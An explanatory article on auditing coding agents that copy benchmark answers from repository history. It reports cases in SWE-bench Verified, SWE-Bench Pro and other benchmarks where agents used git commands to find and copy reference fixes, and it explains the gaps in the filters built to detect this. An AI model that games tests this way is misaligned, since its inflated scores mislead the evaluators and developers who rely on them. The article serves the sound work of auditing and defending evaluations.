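# Auditing coding agents for answers copied from repository history

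## How a repository can contain the answer to its own coding task

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, checks the output and edits code until it judges the task done. Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored programming tasks. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of real bugs that developers of open-source projects fixed long ago. The agent receives a copy of the project from before the fix. If that copy also includes the project's later version history, it contains the fix, and an agent can find it with a command or two and copy it. Auditing for this copying means reading the records of agents' runs to see how often it happened, then blocking access to the history and testing the agents again.

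Results from coding tests feed into decisions about whether and how to release a model, including safety assessments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If a model copies some of its answers, its score overstates what it can repair by itself. Companies also train models on similar tasks, so training may reward the copying.

### From a merged fix to a test

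Most of these benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep and discuss their code. A user there reports a bug in an *issue*, written in ordinary prose, and a developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change that the maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the project. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, SWE-bench's builders scraped merged pull requests and the issues they resolved, then kept only the pull requests that also changed the project's tests. The full set has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, including 850 from the web framework Django. Researchers first documented the leak in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for fairness.

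Each task is made from a merged pull request. The agent starts with the text of the issue and the *base commit*, the state of the project just before the merge. The pull request's changes to the program itself are the *reference fix*, which much of the literature calls the gold patch. Its changes to the tests become the hidden tests. According to OpenAI, which produced the Verified subset in 2024, the model is never shown these tests and passes a problem only if all of them succeed after its change.

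*Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the base commit and pass once the bug is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, applies the same two conditions but starts from pairs of consecutive commits instead of pull requests. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts then turn the developers' loose notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks.

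This procedure judges a change only by whether it passes the tests, not by how the agent arrived at it. Test results are unreliable even when nobody copies anything. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that on 28.5% of them the tests accepted a demonstrably wrong patch. Tests can also reject changes that do what the task asks. When OpenAI had five experienced engineers review suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they judged 249 of the 731 to be broken. In one case that The Decoder describes, the task text asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. An agent that copies the reference fix still passes, because the builders had checked the tests against that fix. The reference fix is therefore the one answer that is all but certain to pass,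 and on a badly specified task it may be the only one.

The same kind of task is also used for training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times. Each attempt, or *rollout*, ends with a run of the tests, and the result determines the reward, which in the simplest scheme is one for a pass and zero for a failure. A rollout that copied the fix gets the same reward as one that worked it out. An update to the model then makes the choices in the rewarded rollouts more probable. Rajan's study treats as training environments both the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and those in R2E-Gym, which researchers built for that purpose. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) notes that a company also needs the containers it uses to evaluate coding agents, in large numbers, to train them.

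### What git keeps after a reset

Nearly all these projects record their history with Git, as a series of *commits*. Each commit is a snapshot of every file, with a message, a date, and the identifier of its parent, the commit before it. Following these identifiers from parent to parent leads to all of a commit's *ancestors*, back to the start of the project. A commit holds no record of what came after it, so someone who runs `git log`, the command that lists history, at the base commit sees only that commit and its ancestors.

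Commit identifiers are long strings of digits and letters, so git lets people attach names to commits. A *branch* is a name that moves forward as developers add commits. A *tag* is a name that stays on one commit, and projects mostly use tags to mark releases. Git keeps the commits themselves in a separate object store, which LogicStar describes as a key–value database of commits, directory listings and file contents. If the last name leading to a commit disappears, the commit stays in the store until a git clean-up removes it, and until then anyone who learns its identifier can still read it.

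The original setup script for a SWE-bench task, which Epoch AI reproduced for a typical Django bug, prepares the history in three steps. `git clone` copies the project from GitHub, including its commits up to that day. `git reset --hard` moves the current branch back to the base commit and makes the files on disk match it. `git remote remove origin` deletes the link to GitHub and the local bookmarks for GitHub's branches. None of these steps deletes a commit from the store, although the files now show the project as it was before the fix. In the Django example, the history takes up 291 of the 330 megabytes that this stage adds to the task's *image*, the frozen file system from which each run starts.

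Suppose a project has five commits in a row, A to E. The base commit is B, the fix is C, a release tag points to D, and E was the newest commit when the repository was cloned. After the reset, the main branch points to B, and plain `git log`, which starts from the current position, lists only B and A. But the tag still points to D, and C is an ancestor of D. The command `git log --all` starts from every named reference, including the tag, so it also lists D and C. Running `git show` with C's identifier then prints the fix line by line, usually with the hidden tests, because the developers merged the two together.

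E is harder to reach because no branch or tag leads to it any more. However, the reset left an entry in the *reflog*, Git's local log of where the current branch has pointed. If that log is gone, `git fsck --lost-found` searches the store for commits that nothing points to. The later commits and the branches, tags and stored objects that belong to them are the task's *future history*.

The builders could have deleted the entire version history, but human developers consult old commits to learn why a line of code is there, and Epoch AI's engineer thought a model should be able to do the same. However, git stores commits from before and after the task's starting point together, and separating them takes more care than the three steps suggest.

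This leak differs from the more familiar concern that a model memorized a benchmark's answers during training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes the two, since a model need not have memorized a solution that ordinary commands can bring into its context during the run. Using new or obscure source code helps prevent memorization, but it doesn't stop a model from finding a fix that is already in the container.

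### The discovery on SWE-bench Verified

An Epoch AI post from 2025 included an early warning about repository history, though its main subject was shrinking SWE-bench's images so that the benchmark would run in an hour. Its author wrote that a model trying to cheat could in theory check out a future tag or find commits that no branch reaches. The author thought this was unlikely to be a problem yet but might become one with later models. Epoch AI left the history in its own images because it wanted them to be identical to those the original scripts produced.

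The estimate held only until early September 2025, when Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's research lab FAIR, posted a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page (issue 465). Within about a week, the newspaper The Star had covered it in *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). Kahn wrote that his group had found "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified. The evidence included *trajectories*, or transcripts, which are full records of agents' runs, with the agents' messages, commands and command outputs.

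The standard example among these runs is one in which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, worked on the task pytest-6202. Pytest is a tool for running tests on Python code, and the task was to fix a small bug that removed the dot from the heading of a failure report when the test's name contained a dot followed by an opening square bracket. The agent had version 5.2.4 of the project. It listed commits with `git log --all`, filtered the list for words related to the bug, and found the later commit that fixed it. It then wrote that this was a real bug, "already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest", and that it needed to apply the same fix, which it did.

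The run contains every step of a *history look-up*, an attempt to find the reference fix in future history instead of working it out, and the agent described what it was doing in plain words. The run is much weaker evidence that the look-up changed the result. The pytest issue already identified the faulty line and included the proposed replacement, so a competent agent could probably have passed without any history. A trajectory can show that an agent copied, but finding out what the agent would have done without access to the history requires a separate experiment.

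Members of the SWE-bench team publicly called the leak a classic bug. The setup had included code that they believed was enough to hide later commits, but it was not. One member said the leak was discovered late because only recent models had begun to use the loophole, and guessed that these models had learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend, during the later stages of their training. The team also promised a website where anyone could browse and search the trajectories.

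The team said that very few agents had used the loophole, that those agents had done so in very few runs, and that the overall trends had not changed, but it did not base this estimate on a count. The comment it cited in support reported only a quick preliminary search and acknowledged that there was no method for checking the existing trajectories automatically. The estimate may well have been right for the agents of 2025, but the team had no way to show this, and the estimate would not carry over to stronger agents in any case.

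The repair followed soon after. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, credits it to PR 471, which removed future history from SWE-bench's images, and to a further clean-up in early 2026, PR 533. These changes did not fix copies that people had already downloaded. Jain wrote for Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor had downloaded its images before the fix, so its copies still contained the future history.

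### The same fault in other benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro is the most instructive of the later cases because its designers had worked hard to prevent leaks through training data. They picked public projects under copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source, in the hope that AI companies would avoid training on such code. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that the containers set the project to the base commit but could still hold objects, branches, tags and reflogs from after that commit. Someone had reported this in 2025 as issue 7 on the benchmark's page.

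The flaw was still unfixed in spring 2026, when *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) traced an implausible jump in one model's score to it. In the published run, the agent searched all branches and tags for a function's name, found a recent commit, remarked that it was exactly what was needed and used git to display the full change. Adams, Patankar and Martin, who work on evaluations at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, sent Scale AI a fix, PR 94.

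Adams and colleagues then checked related benchmarks. Multi-SWE-bench had the same fault, and they submitted a fix there too (PR 101). SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but the code for building them was not, so anyone who rebuilt the images would reintroduce the leak. In SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the original method to other programming languages, the builders had removed the other branches but left tags that might lead to the solution.

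*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a study of the software that turns a model into an agent, reports that manual inspection found later commits, including the reference fixes, in the containers of at least some copies of Multilingual. The image-building code removed future history only for Python projects. For every other language it removed the link to GitHub but left the local history intact. Task descriptions sometimes also contained the pull request number, which an agent could use to search for the repair commit. The two findings probably differ because the teams had images from different builds. Whether a given run could reach the fix depends on which image the evaluators used, and on who built it and when, so the benchmark's name is not enough to tell.

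In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied the correct solution from the commit history. By then SWE-Bench Pro had become a leading measure of progress, and the best pass rate on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Harbor's repackaged version, *cais/swebenchpro*, now offers all 731 tasks with the history isolated and access to GitHub blocked.

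The same fault occurs in benchmarks outside the SWE-bench family. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which an agent was asked to repair a security flaw. The agent noticed from the bug report that an earlier change had caused the problem, decided to look for the original fix, and ran a single `git log` query for issue number 56. After it read the commit that the query returned, its patch passed both the developer's test and a check against the input that had triggered the flaw. The paper calls the leak structural, because projects usually fix a flaw within a few commits of the version that contains it, and any benchmark that includes the later history therefore includes the fix. It does not blame the agent, arguing that a developer with the same task and repository would have done exactly the same thing.

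## What counts as exploiting repository history

An agent may run a dozen git commands while it repairs a bug, and most of them have nothing to do with copying. To count history look-ups, we therefore need to make the earlier definition exact enough to exclude ordinary work. An agent makes a history look-up when it tries to reach material in its local repository outside the base commit and its ancestors, in order to find out how the project's developers fixed the bug.

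The word "tries" includes failed attempts. "Local repository" excludes the web, and "outside the base commit and its ancestors" excludes the history that any developer would have had at the time. The final clause, about purpose, excludes an agent that comes across a later commit by accident. Researchers disagree about several of these conditions, so two teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

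### Four places to find an answer

An agent can find a finished repair in a repository's future history or elsewhere. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) use the term *agentic shortcutting* for any action that satisfies a benchmark's checks without independently doing the engineering task. They sort these actions by where the information comes from.

- *Upstream* covers the project's public home and anything downloaded from it. An agent might clone the project from GitHub, fetch the corrected file, install a newer release as a package, or read the pull request.
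- *Local git* covers future commits that the agent can reach without a network, for instance by listing all history or searching for commits that no name leads to.
- *Memory* covers code that the model reconstructs from its training data.
- *Other* covers the rest, such as a newer copy of the project in a package cache, or a stray file with the task's hidden tests.

Ludwig and colleagues categorize a run by where the agent got the information, regardless of which command it used. They classify a run as upstream if the agent adds GitHub as a remote, fetches from it and then reads the fix with `git show`, but as local git if the agent uses `git show` on a commit that came with the container.

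Memory needs a separate rule because a model has no control over what code was in its training data. The team counts recall as exploitation only when the agent acts on it, for example by writing a remembered function into a file. They don't count speculation in the agent's visible reasoning about what the developers probably did.

The categories matter because each needs a different remedy. Benchmark builders can delete future commits and cut off network access, but they cannot remove what a model remembers. Agents also switch between sources. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, tried local git in 19.8% of runs with network access and 38.7% without it. Attempts from memory rose from 32.8% to 57.2%. One run can fall into several categories, so the percentages cannot be added together. An auditor who checks only git would miss many of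 these attempts, and one who counts all the categories together could not tell whether cleaning the repository had helped.

### Where the permitted past ends

Under the NVIDIA team's rule, an agent may inspect the base commit and any of its ancestors. In the earlier example with commits A to E, the agent may read A and B but not C, D or E. The rule allows A and B because a developer fixing the bug at commit B would have had both on disk.

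Real projects have branches, however, so a commit can be earlier than the base commit without being its ancestor. Suppose the developers maintain version 4 of a program while they build version 5, and the base commit is on the version 5 branch. A repair made on the version 4 branch a week before the base commit is not its ancestor. The rule given to the NVIDIA judges permits ancestors and forbids future commits, so it does not cover this repair. A stricter prompt that the team wrote for the agents themselves rules it out by forbidding every commit, tag or reference outside the current branch.

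Others draw the line by date. *FrogNano* (2026), a study of training a small coding agent, treats reading a commit as legitimate if the commit predates the base commit or appears in ordinary `git log`. Epoch AI sets an earlier cut-off. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it now starts each run by removing all history after the original GitHub issue. The issue usually predates the base commit, so taken literally, this rule would also remove commits that the agent could legitimately have seen. The page may just be loosely worded, but someone comparing two "clean" scores would want to know which cut-off each one used.

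The larger disagreement is about purpose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) counts `git log --all` as honest work, even when it lists future commits, because engineers run it routinely and the agent was not looking for those commits. It counts the agent as cheating once it looks for the upstream fix. The NVIDIA judges, by contrast, include `git log --all` among their examples of cheating. They excuse an agent that merely lists branches or tags, but only if its reasoning shows no intent to cheat and it does not combine the listing with a forbidden command.

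*Coding or Cheating?* also grades offences by severity. Reading future commits through ordinary names is low-level, and recovering objects that no name leads to is high-level, because an engineer would rarely need to do it. This grading makes sense as a measure of how hard the agent was trying, but not of damage to the score, since the agent gets the same fix either way and it passes the same tests.

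The broadest rule applies regardless of why the agent looked at the history. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the evaluators disable `git log` and `git show` where the agent's software permits it. Otherwise, they search the record of the run afterwards and mark a successful run as failed if either command appears.

Suppose an agent runs `git log --all` at the start, finds nothing useful and fixes the bug on its own. The NVIDIA judges would record an attempt. *Coding or Cheating?* would call the run honest, and *FrogNano* would find no leak, because it requires evidence that later material about the same issue influenced the submitted change. Under the broadest rule, the agent would lose its pass. A percentage of "cheating" runs therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

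The purpose test seems the fairest to the agent, and it need not miss many cases. If an agent innocently lists the full history, notices the fix and then opens it, the test still catches the agent because it opened the fix on purpose. However, auditors must infer purpose from the agent's visible reasoning, which may be brief or missing. The two-command rule avoids this problem but fails agents for reading history they were allowed to read.

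### Attempt, success and aided pass

Ludwig and colleagues give each run one of three verdicts for every source: not attempted, attempted or successful. An attempt is successful only if the agent obtained hidden information that plausibly helped it. An agent that opens a future commit and finds only a spelling correction has made an attempt but not a successful one. The team separately counts successful runs that also passed the tests, calling them *aided passes*.

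An invented example shows how the levels differ. An agent has to repair a calendar library that rejects time zones with half-hour offsets. It runs `git log --all --grep=offset`, sees a later commit titled "Accept half-hour offsets" and opens it. The commit changes two files, but the agent copies the new parsing rule from one, overlooks the other, and submits. A hidden test fails. This run contains an attempt and a success but no aided pass, so an auditor who examined only passing runs would miss it.

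If the agent had copied both files, the tests would have passed and the run would have been an aided pass. Now suppose the builders had removed the future commits beforehand, so the same search returned nothing, and the agent worked out the parsing rule from the code and passed all the tests. That run would include an attempted look-up and a pass, but the agent would have passed without help from the history. Anyone who subtracts all passing runs with a look-up, without checking whether the look-up succeeded, would wrongly subtract this one.

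The NVIDIA results show an extreme gap between attempts and successes. The team had purged future commits and tags from its containers, so attempts to exploit local git never succeeded in any of its runs. Yet on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 attempted local git in 60.9% of runs when it had no network. Attempts are evidence of what a model tends to do even when they fail, because success depends just as much on what the builders left in the containers.

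An aided-pass verdict, like the one on the pytest task, requires only that the information plausibly helped, so it does not prove that the agent would have failed without the look-up.

### Hard cases

A search for a pull-request number is the most common borderline case. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, includes an example from WinForms, Microsoft's library for building Windows desktop programs. The agent asked in its reasoning what pull request 8486 was, then ran `git log --grep="8486"`. The study classifies this as repository-history mining because the agent was searching for where a change came from when it should have been debugging the current code.

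That is a weak reason. Developers often trace the origin of a suspicious line, and the pull request that introduced a bug is an excellent place to learn why the bug exists. The printed command also lacks `--all`, so after a normal reset it would not list any later commits. The study itself describes only a conditional risk, that the search could expose the fix if future commits are present.

Whether searching history for a pull request number counts as exploitation depends on which pull request the number belongs to. *Claw-SWE-Bench* found some of these numbers in task descriptions, and an agent that searches all history for one of them is looking for the fix, or at least will find it. An agent that searches for a number from an old code comment is probably looking for the cause of the problem. Sometimes the agent cannot know which it has found until it opens the commit, and the verdict should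 then depend on what it does next. If it sees a later fix, closes it and returns to the code, it has done little wrong, but its pass no longer shows that it could have solved the task without seeing the answer.

An agent that looks at the fix only to check finished work may still be exploiting repository history. Suppose it has written and tested its own repair, then opens the future commit to see whether the developers did the same. *FrogNano* would count this as exploitation only if what the agent read influenced the submission. Ludwig and colleagues tell their judges to count it whatever reason the agent gives, including "for reference" and verification.

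The stricter rule has the better case here, because an agent that has already finished its solution can still benefit from seeing the reference fix. If its repair differs from the fix, it may revise. If the two match, it can stop testing and submit with more confidence than its own work justified. The commit usually includes the hidden tests as well, so the agent can check its work against them. A fair auditor would record an attempt in every such run, and a success when the agent afterwards changed its code or dropped a doubt.

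A *regression* is a bug that developers have already fixed once and that a later change has brought back. The original fix may be in an ancestor of the base commit, which the agent is allowed to read. *FrogNano* treats reading an ancestor to identify a regression as ordinary debugging, even when the old code closely resembles the reference fix. An auditor therefore has to find out where the agent's code came from, because resemblance alone doesn't show that the agent exploited the history.

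This distinction determines how to classify the security repair in which an agent searched for issue number 56. The software was bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous HTML from text submitted by users. It converted HTML tag names to lower case before comparing them, which turned a certain non-English letter into an ordinary English one. An attacker could use that letter to get a script tag past the filter. The agent found commit 5793ebc, which made the same change as the upstream fix for the new bug, and followed it almost line for line.

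*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* presents this as a leak of git history. But the reference fix for the task is a different commit, 524f142, which closed issue 111. In their release notes, bluemonday's maintainers describe issue 111 as a regression of an earlier fix (microcosm-cc, *Releases*). According to the bug report, the earlier bug was issue 56. The agent also referred to "the fix pattern used before" in its final message. So the commit it found was very probably the old fix, which was already in the permitted history when the bug came back.

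On that reading, the agent did not make a history look-up at all. The container held the later fix because the researchers had deliberately kept the full history for this run, but the agent did not need it. Removing only the future commits would not have changed the outcome. The study's normal set-up would have, because it replaces the whole history with a single commit. That also removes earlier commits that a maintainer would have had on the day of the report. The study partly concedes the point when it notes that, for regressions, an older commit may already contain the answer.

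### Whether an unforbidden look-up is cheating

Most of the literature calls look-ups cheating or hacking. The argument for these terms claims that the score is meant to measure problem solving, that skill at finding an existing fix is worth nothing outside the test because a new bug has no fix to find, and that the agent could tell the source was off limits. If all three claims hold, an agent that copies the fix gets credit for an ability it did not show, by means it knew to be illegitimate. Each claim has drawn an objection, and the third claim is by far the weakest.

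One objection to the claim about measurement is that a benchmark measures whatever its rules permit, and the usual rules require only that the tests pass. Jain grants that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase, and that broad access may then be part of the task. A score from such a test would be legitimate if its publishers described it that way. But readers take a pass rate on the SWE-bench family as the share of bugs a model can repair, and nobody reports it as the share a model can either repair or find an existing fix for.

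The claim about new bugs holds for most look-ups but is too broad. Developers sometimes face a bug that somebody has already fixed, perhaps on another branch or in a newer release, and good developers check for an existing fix. Prior work on a related problem is even more common. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program and found smallpt, a small public renderer, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task but was not a copy of its solution. The Poolside team did not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a problem to similar solved ones is a central engineering skill.

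Most of these cases can be separated by asking whether the information would have existed when a developer first faced the bug. Smallpt and bluemonday's old repair pass this test. A future commit fails it, even if the agent came upon it innocently, and so does a fix remembered from training. The two papers classify remembered fixes differently because they apply different but reasonable criteria. Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA count acting on a remembered fix as a shortcut, since they are asking whether the agent's success would carry over to a new bug. *Coding or Cheating?* classifies recall as honest because its criterion is whether the agent reached for something outside what it had been given.

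The claim that the agent could tell it was exploiting the history is open to the obvious objection that engineers read history and agents learned their habits from them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes containers that expose the fix to an agent "in the course of ordinary exploration".

The prompt often doesn't forbid using repository history. The standard instructions in the NVIDIA experiments come from mini-swe-agent, a simple program for running a model as an agent. They include a list of boundaries, which tells the agent not to change tests or configuration files. They don't mention history or the web, and they allow the agent to use any tool available in the environment. An agent that took the list as complete would conclude that it was allowed to read future commits. The judges' prompt described it as critical that the agent write its own solution from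 scratch, but the standard instructions didn't include this requirement.

An agent's own words are not enough to establish whether it exploited the repository history. In the run that Adams and colleagues published, the agent said it would search the history for changes that "might give us a reference implementation". It plainly wanted existing code to follow and did not try to hide this. In a case that Jain reports, an agent working on the command-line tool jq tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of jq installed on the system, but the bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. It knew that a fix existed, but it may not have known that using it was forbidden, since developers at work would normally reuse an existing fix rather than spend time writing their own.

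An agent that realised it was taking a test might well understand that copying defeats the purpose. Jain thinks stronger models can sometimes infer that they are being tested. But an auditor would need evidence that the agent had inferred this in the particular run, and most look-ups come with none.

Adams and colleagues concede that an agent may not have been "sufficiently instructed and aligned on what constitutes cheating", so they added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt. It forbids using online solutions or hints specific to the task, or copying solutions from other branches, tags or logs in the project. In early tests, the sentence reduced look-ups but didn't eliminate them. Its more important effect here is to make the rule clear, so that auditors can fairly penalise any look-ups they still find.

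This seems right, provided the ban is clear. Poolside's wording is not quite clear enough, because "logs" could include the current branch's log. An agent that copied bluemonday's old repair would then be breaking the rule by reading permitted history. The NVIDIA ban is more exact about git because it explicitly covers everything outside the current branch. It also forbids the agent to recall upstream code from memory, which is strange because a model may not be able to tell a function it remembers from one it has just thought of. A ban settles the question of blame only for conduct that the agent can recognise and avoid.

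Jain replies that access to history or the web becomes a problem when it changes what the score means, whether or not the agent knew better. On this view, the people running an evaluation should decide what they want to measure, build the environment to match and report the set-up. This is the more useful test for anyone reading a benchmark table, because a look-up inflates the score by the same amount even if it was innocent.

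In an experiment in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, researchers instructed two Qwen models to inspect the git history and left the future commits in place. Both models scored far higher than they did in cleaned containers. They weren't cheating, since they did what they were told, but their higher scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well they repair bugs.

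## Finding look-ups by the commands an agent ran

An agent has to run a command to read future history, and its trajectory records that command. The audit that takes the least work therefore uses a *command-pattern filter*, a fixed rule that searches trajectories for particular commands and outputs. The filter takes almost no compute to run on thousands of trajectories, and it gives the same result every time. But it ignores the agent's stated reasons, so it cannot apply a definition that depends on the agent's purpose.

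### From a transcript to a flag

The filter first extracts the *tool calls*, the points where the agent ran a command or edited a file, along with their outputs. Searching the whole text for "git log" would also match prompts and commands that the agent mentioned but never ran. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a paper from AWS, included `git log -p` in the prompt when it told Qwen models to inspect the history. A text search would have flagged every one of those runs, even if the agent had ignored the instruction.

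The next step is to recognise history commands. Agents often join several commands on one line, so the filter has to split the line and check each part. Git also accepts options before the subcommand, so `git --no-pager log` lists history without containing the phrase "git log". The filter should leave out commands that only review the agent's own edits, such as `git status` or a plain `git diff`. *FrogNano* lists these as legitimate patterns that look suspicious.

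The filter then works out which commits each command reached. A command can name a commit by its identifier, by a tag, or by a position such as `HEAD~3`, which means three commits before the current one. Positions shift when the agent makes a commit, so the filter has to interpret them as they stood when the command ran. If the command names no commit, as with `git log --all`, the filter takes the identifiers from the output. The auditor therefore needs to know the base commit and keep a copy of the repository that includes its future history. These requirements are easy to neglect. For example, *FrogNano*'s worked example lists the base commit as "unavailable".

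Git can test whether a commit belongs to the permitted past. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor X B` succeeds if commit X is the base commit B or one of its ancestors. In the earlier example with commits A to E, A passes and C fails. Commits that the agent made during the run would also fail, so the filter has to ignore them.

The judges in *FrogNano* rely on indirect signs instead, and the one they rank highest is a commit date earlier than the base commit's. This usually works, but git by default shows the date the author wrote the change. If a developer writes a fix on Monday and merges it on Friday, and the base commit dates from Wednesday, the fix will look older than the base commit even though it belongs to the future history. Issue numbers are a worse guide. *FrogNano* warns that Django's tasks carry GitHub pull-request numbers while its commit messages cite tickets from a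 separate tracker, so a commit with a higher number may be years older. The ancestor test avoids both problems.

Finally, the filter compares the output with the lines that the reference fix adds. It ignores added lines that are too common to be evidence, such as a lone closing bracket. It also ignores lines that were already in the code at the base commit, even if their indentation differed, because the agent could see those anyway. If enough of the remaining lines appear in the output, the agent has probably seen the fix.

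An agent that has solved the bug by itself and runs `git diff` to check its work will display lines that match the fix, so the filter must ignore lines the agent had already written. The filter must also check the output as the agent received it. The AWS team's software cuts the middle out of long outputs, so an agent might open the right commit and never see the relevant part.

The whole procedure looks like this:

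```
for each run:
    for each tool call that reads repository history:
        flag "history command"
        outside = commits the call names or lists, except
                  the base commit, its ancestors
                  and the agent's own commits
        if outside is not empty:
            flag "outside commit"
            if the output shows distinctive lines of the
               reference fix that the agent had not yet written:
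                flag "fix displayed"
```

The filter compares a command's output with the reference fix only if the command reached an outside commit. This avoids falsely flagging agents that investigate regressions. An old commit may contain lines that a later change removed and the fix restored. Those lines are missing at the base commit and match the fix, but the agent was allowed to read them.

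### Three rules of rising strictness

An auditor can use any of the three flags to decide whether to count a run. The history-command rule is the easiest to apply because it needs neither the repository nor the reference fix. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (April 2026) marks a passing run as failed if its trace contains `git log` or `git show`, because these commands may directly expose future commits or patches.

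The policy is uneven because the evaluators apply this penalty only to agents whose settings can't block the commands. If an agent's software blocks `git log`, the agent can still solve the task another way, but if the software allows the command, an agent that runs it loses the pass even if it saw only old commits. A comparison between two agents could therefore partly reflect which one had the block. The study's description of the rule doesn't include the number of passes removed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Besides being too broad, the rule is incomplete because it covers only two of the commands that read history.

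The outside-commit rule clears an agent that reads only the ordinary log. It would probably also clear the bluemonday repair in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, where the agent seems to have read an earlier fix in the history it was allowed to see. It would still flag an agent that routinely lists all history but ignores the later commits, so it suits auditors who count that as an attempted look-up.

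This rule stops working once someone has removed the future history, because there are no outside commits left to reach. In the NVIDIA team's purged containers, it would have reported zero for every model, however often the model tried local git. To count attempts in such a container, a filter has to examine what the agent tried to look up. *The Verification Horizon* treats a search for a pull-request number connected to the fix as a sign of an attempt, and *FrogNano* has a category for searches that use the task's own number. These searches are easy to match if the filter knows the right numbers, but finding those numbers is harder in projects with two numbering systems.

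The fix-displayed rule is the strictest, and the AWS team used a narrow version of it on SWE-Bench Pro. The team counted a run only if the agent ran `git show` on the exact identifier of the reference fix and then passed the tests. When the repositories still contained their future history, Claude Opus 4.6 had such runs on 4.67% of the benchmark's 731 tasks (about 34), GPT-5.4 on 5.33% (about 39), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.32%. Four of the other ten models had rates between 0.2% and 1.1%, and six had no such runs.

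The team calls its count a lower bound. The count leaves out agents that saw the same lines in a merge or release commit, in a comparison between two versions, or in a later commit that repeated the edit. It also leaves out commit messages that reveal where the bug is without showing the fix. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points, more than the count for that model, when the team removed the future history.

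However, this figure is a lower bound only on how often agents saw the fix before passing. Some of these agents may not have needed the fix to pass, as the AWS team acknowledges.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a much higher figure for the same model on the same benchmark. Datacurve, the company that built DeepSWE, labeled more than 12% of the Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed on SWE-Bench Pro "CHEATED". Part of the difference may arise because the AWS team divided by all tasks, including those the model failed. The AWS team's count is about 8% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 passed. The two teams also used different software and different samples of runs, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining difference comes from look-ups that the AWS rule missed.

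VentureBeat also reports that most models ignored the history and Claude did not. That doesn't fit the AWS results, in which GPT-5.4 had the highest count of the thirteen models and four of the six Claude models had rates of about 1% or less. How often a model opens the fix seems to depend on the model, the software and the prompt, so a count from one set-up is weak evidence about a developer's models in general.

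### What each kind of error costs

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that contain a look-up. *Recall* is the share of all look-ups that the filter flags. A broader filter usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 runs, and 60 of them contain a look-up. A broad rule flags 300 runs and a narrow rule flags 40.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
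|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 300 | 40 |
| Look-ups caught | 58 | 40 |
| Look-ups missed | 2 | 20 |
| Honest runs flagged | 242 | 0 |
| Precision | 19% | 100% |
| Recall | 97% | 67% |

The model looked up answers in 6% of runs. The broad rule flagged 30%, five times too many, and the narrow rule flagged 4%, so neither count is a good estimate of the true rate.

Precision matters more when a flag alone can lead to a failed run, a public accusation against a named model, or a changed reward during training. If the auditor fails every run that the broad rule flags, 242 honest runs are penalised, and agents that habitually consult old commits are affected most. Recall matters more when the auditor wants to claim that a set of results is clean, because the narrow rule would leave a third of the look-ups in it. Recall also matters more when the flags only select runs for closer reading, since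 reading 300 runs to find 58 look-ups is tedious but much better than reading 1,000.

*FrogNano* uses its rules in this second way. The rules search an agent's commands, outputs, test edits, submitted changes and claims of success, and they flagged 546 of 2,499 runs. Language-model judges upheld 31 of the flags, a precision of 5.7%. (The paper's main text gives slightly different rates.) The rules looked for every kind of reward hacking, including weakened tests, so this figure is not the precision for history look-ups alone. History commands produced many of the false alarms, and the paper says that most matches on these commands come from ordinary investigation of regressions. It therefore uses history commands only to select runs for review, never to decide the verdict.

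Precision depends on how common look-ups are as well as on the rules, so a figure as low as 5.7% doesn't necessarily mean that the rules are bad. In the invented example, the broad rule flags about 26% of honest runs. Suppose the auditor applies it to a model that looks up answers in only 6 of 1,000 runs. The rule still catches nearly all of the look-ups, but it also flags about 256 of the 994 honest runs, and its precision falls from 19% to about 2%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a filter's precision on one model will hold for the next.

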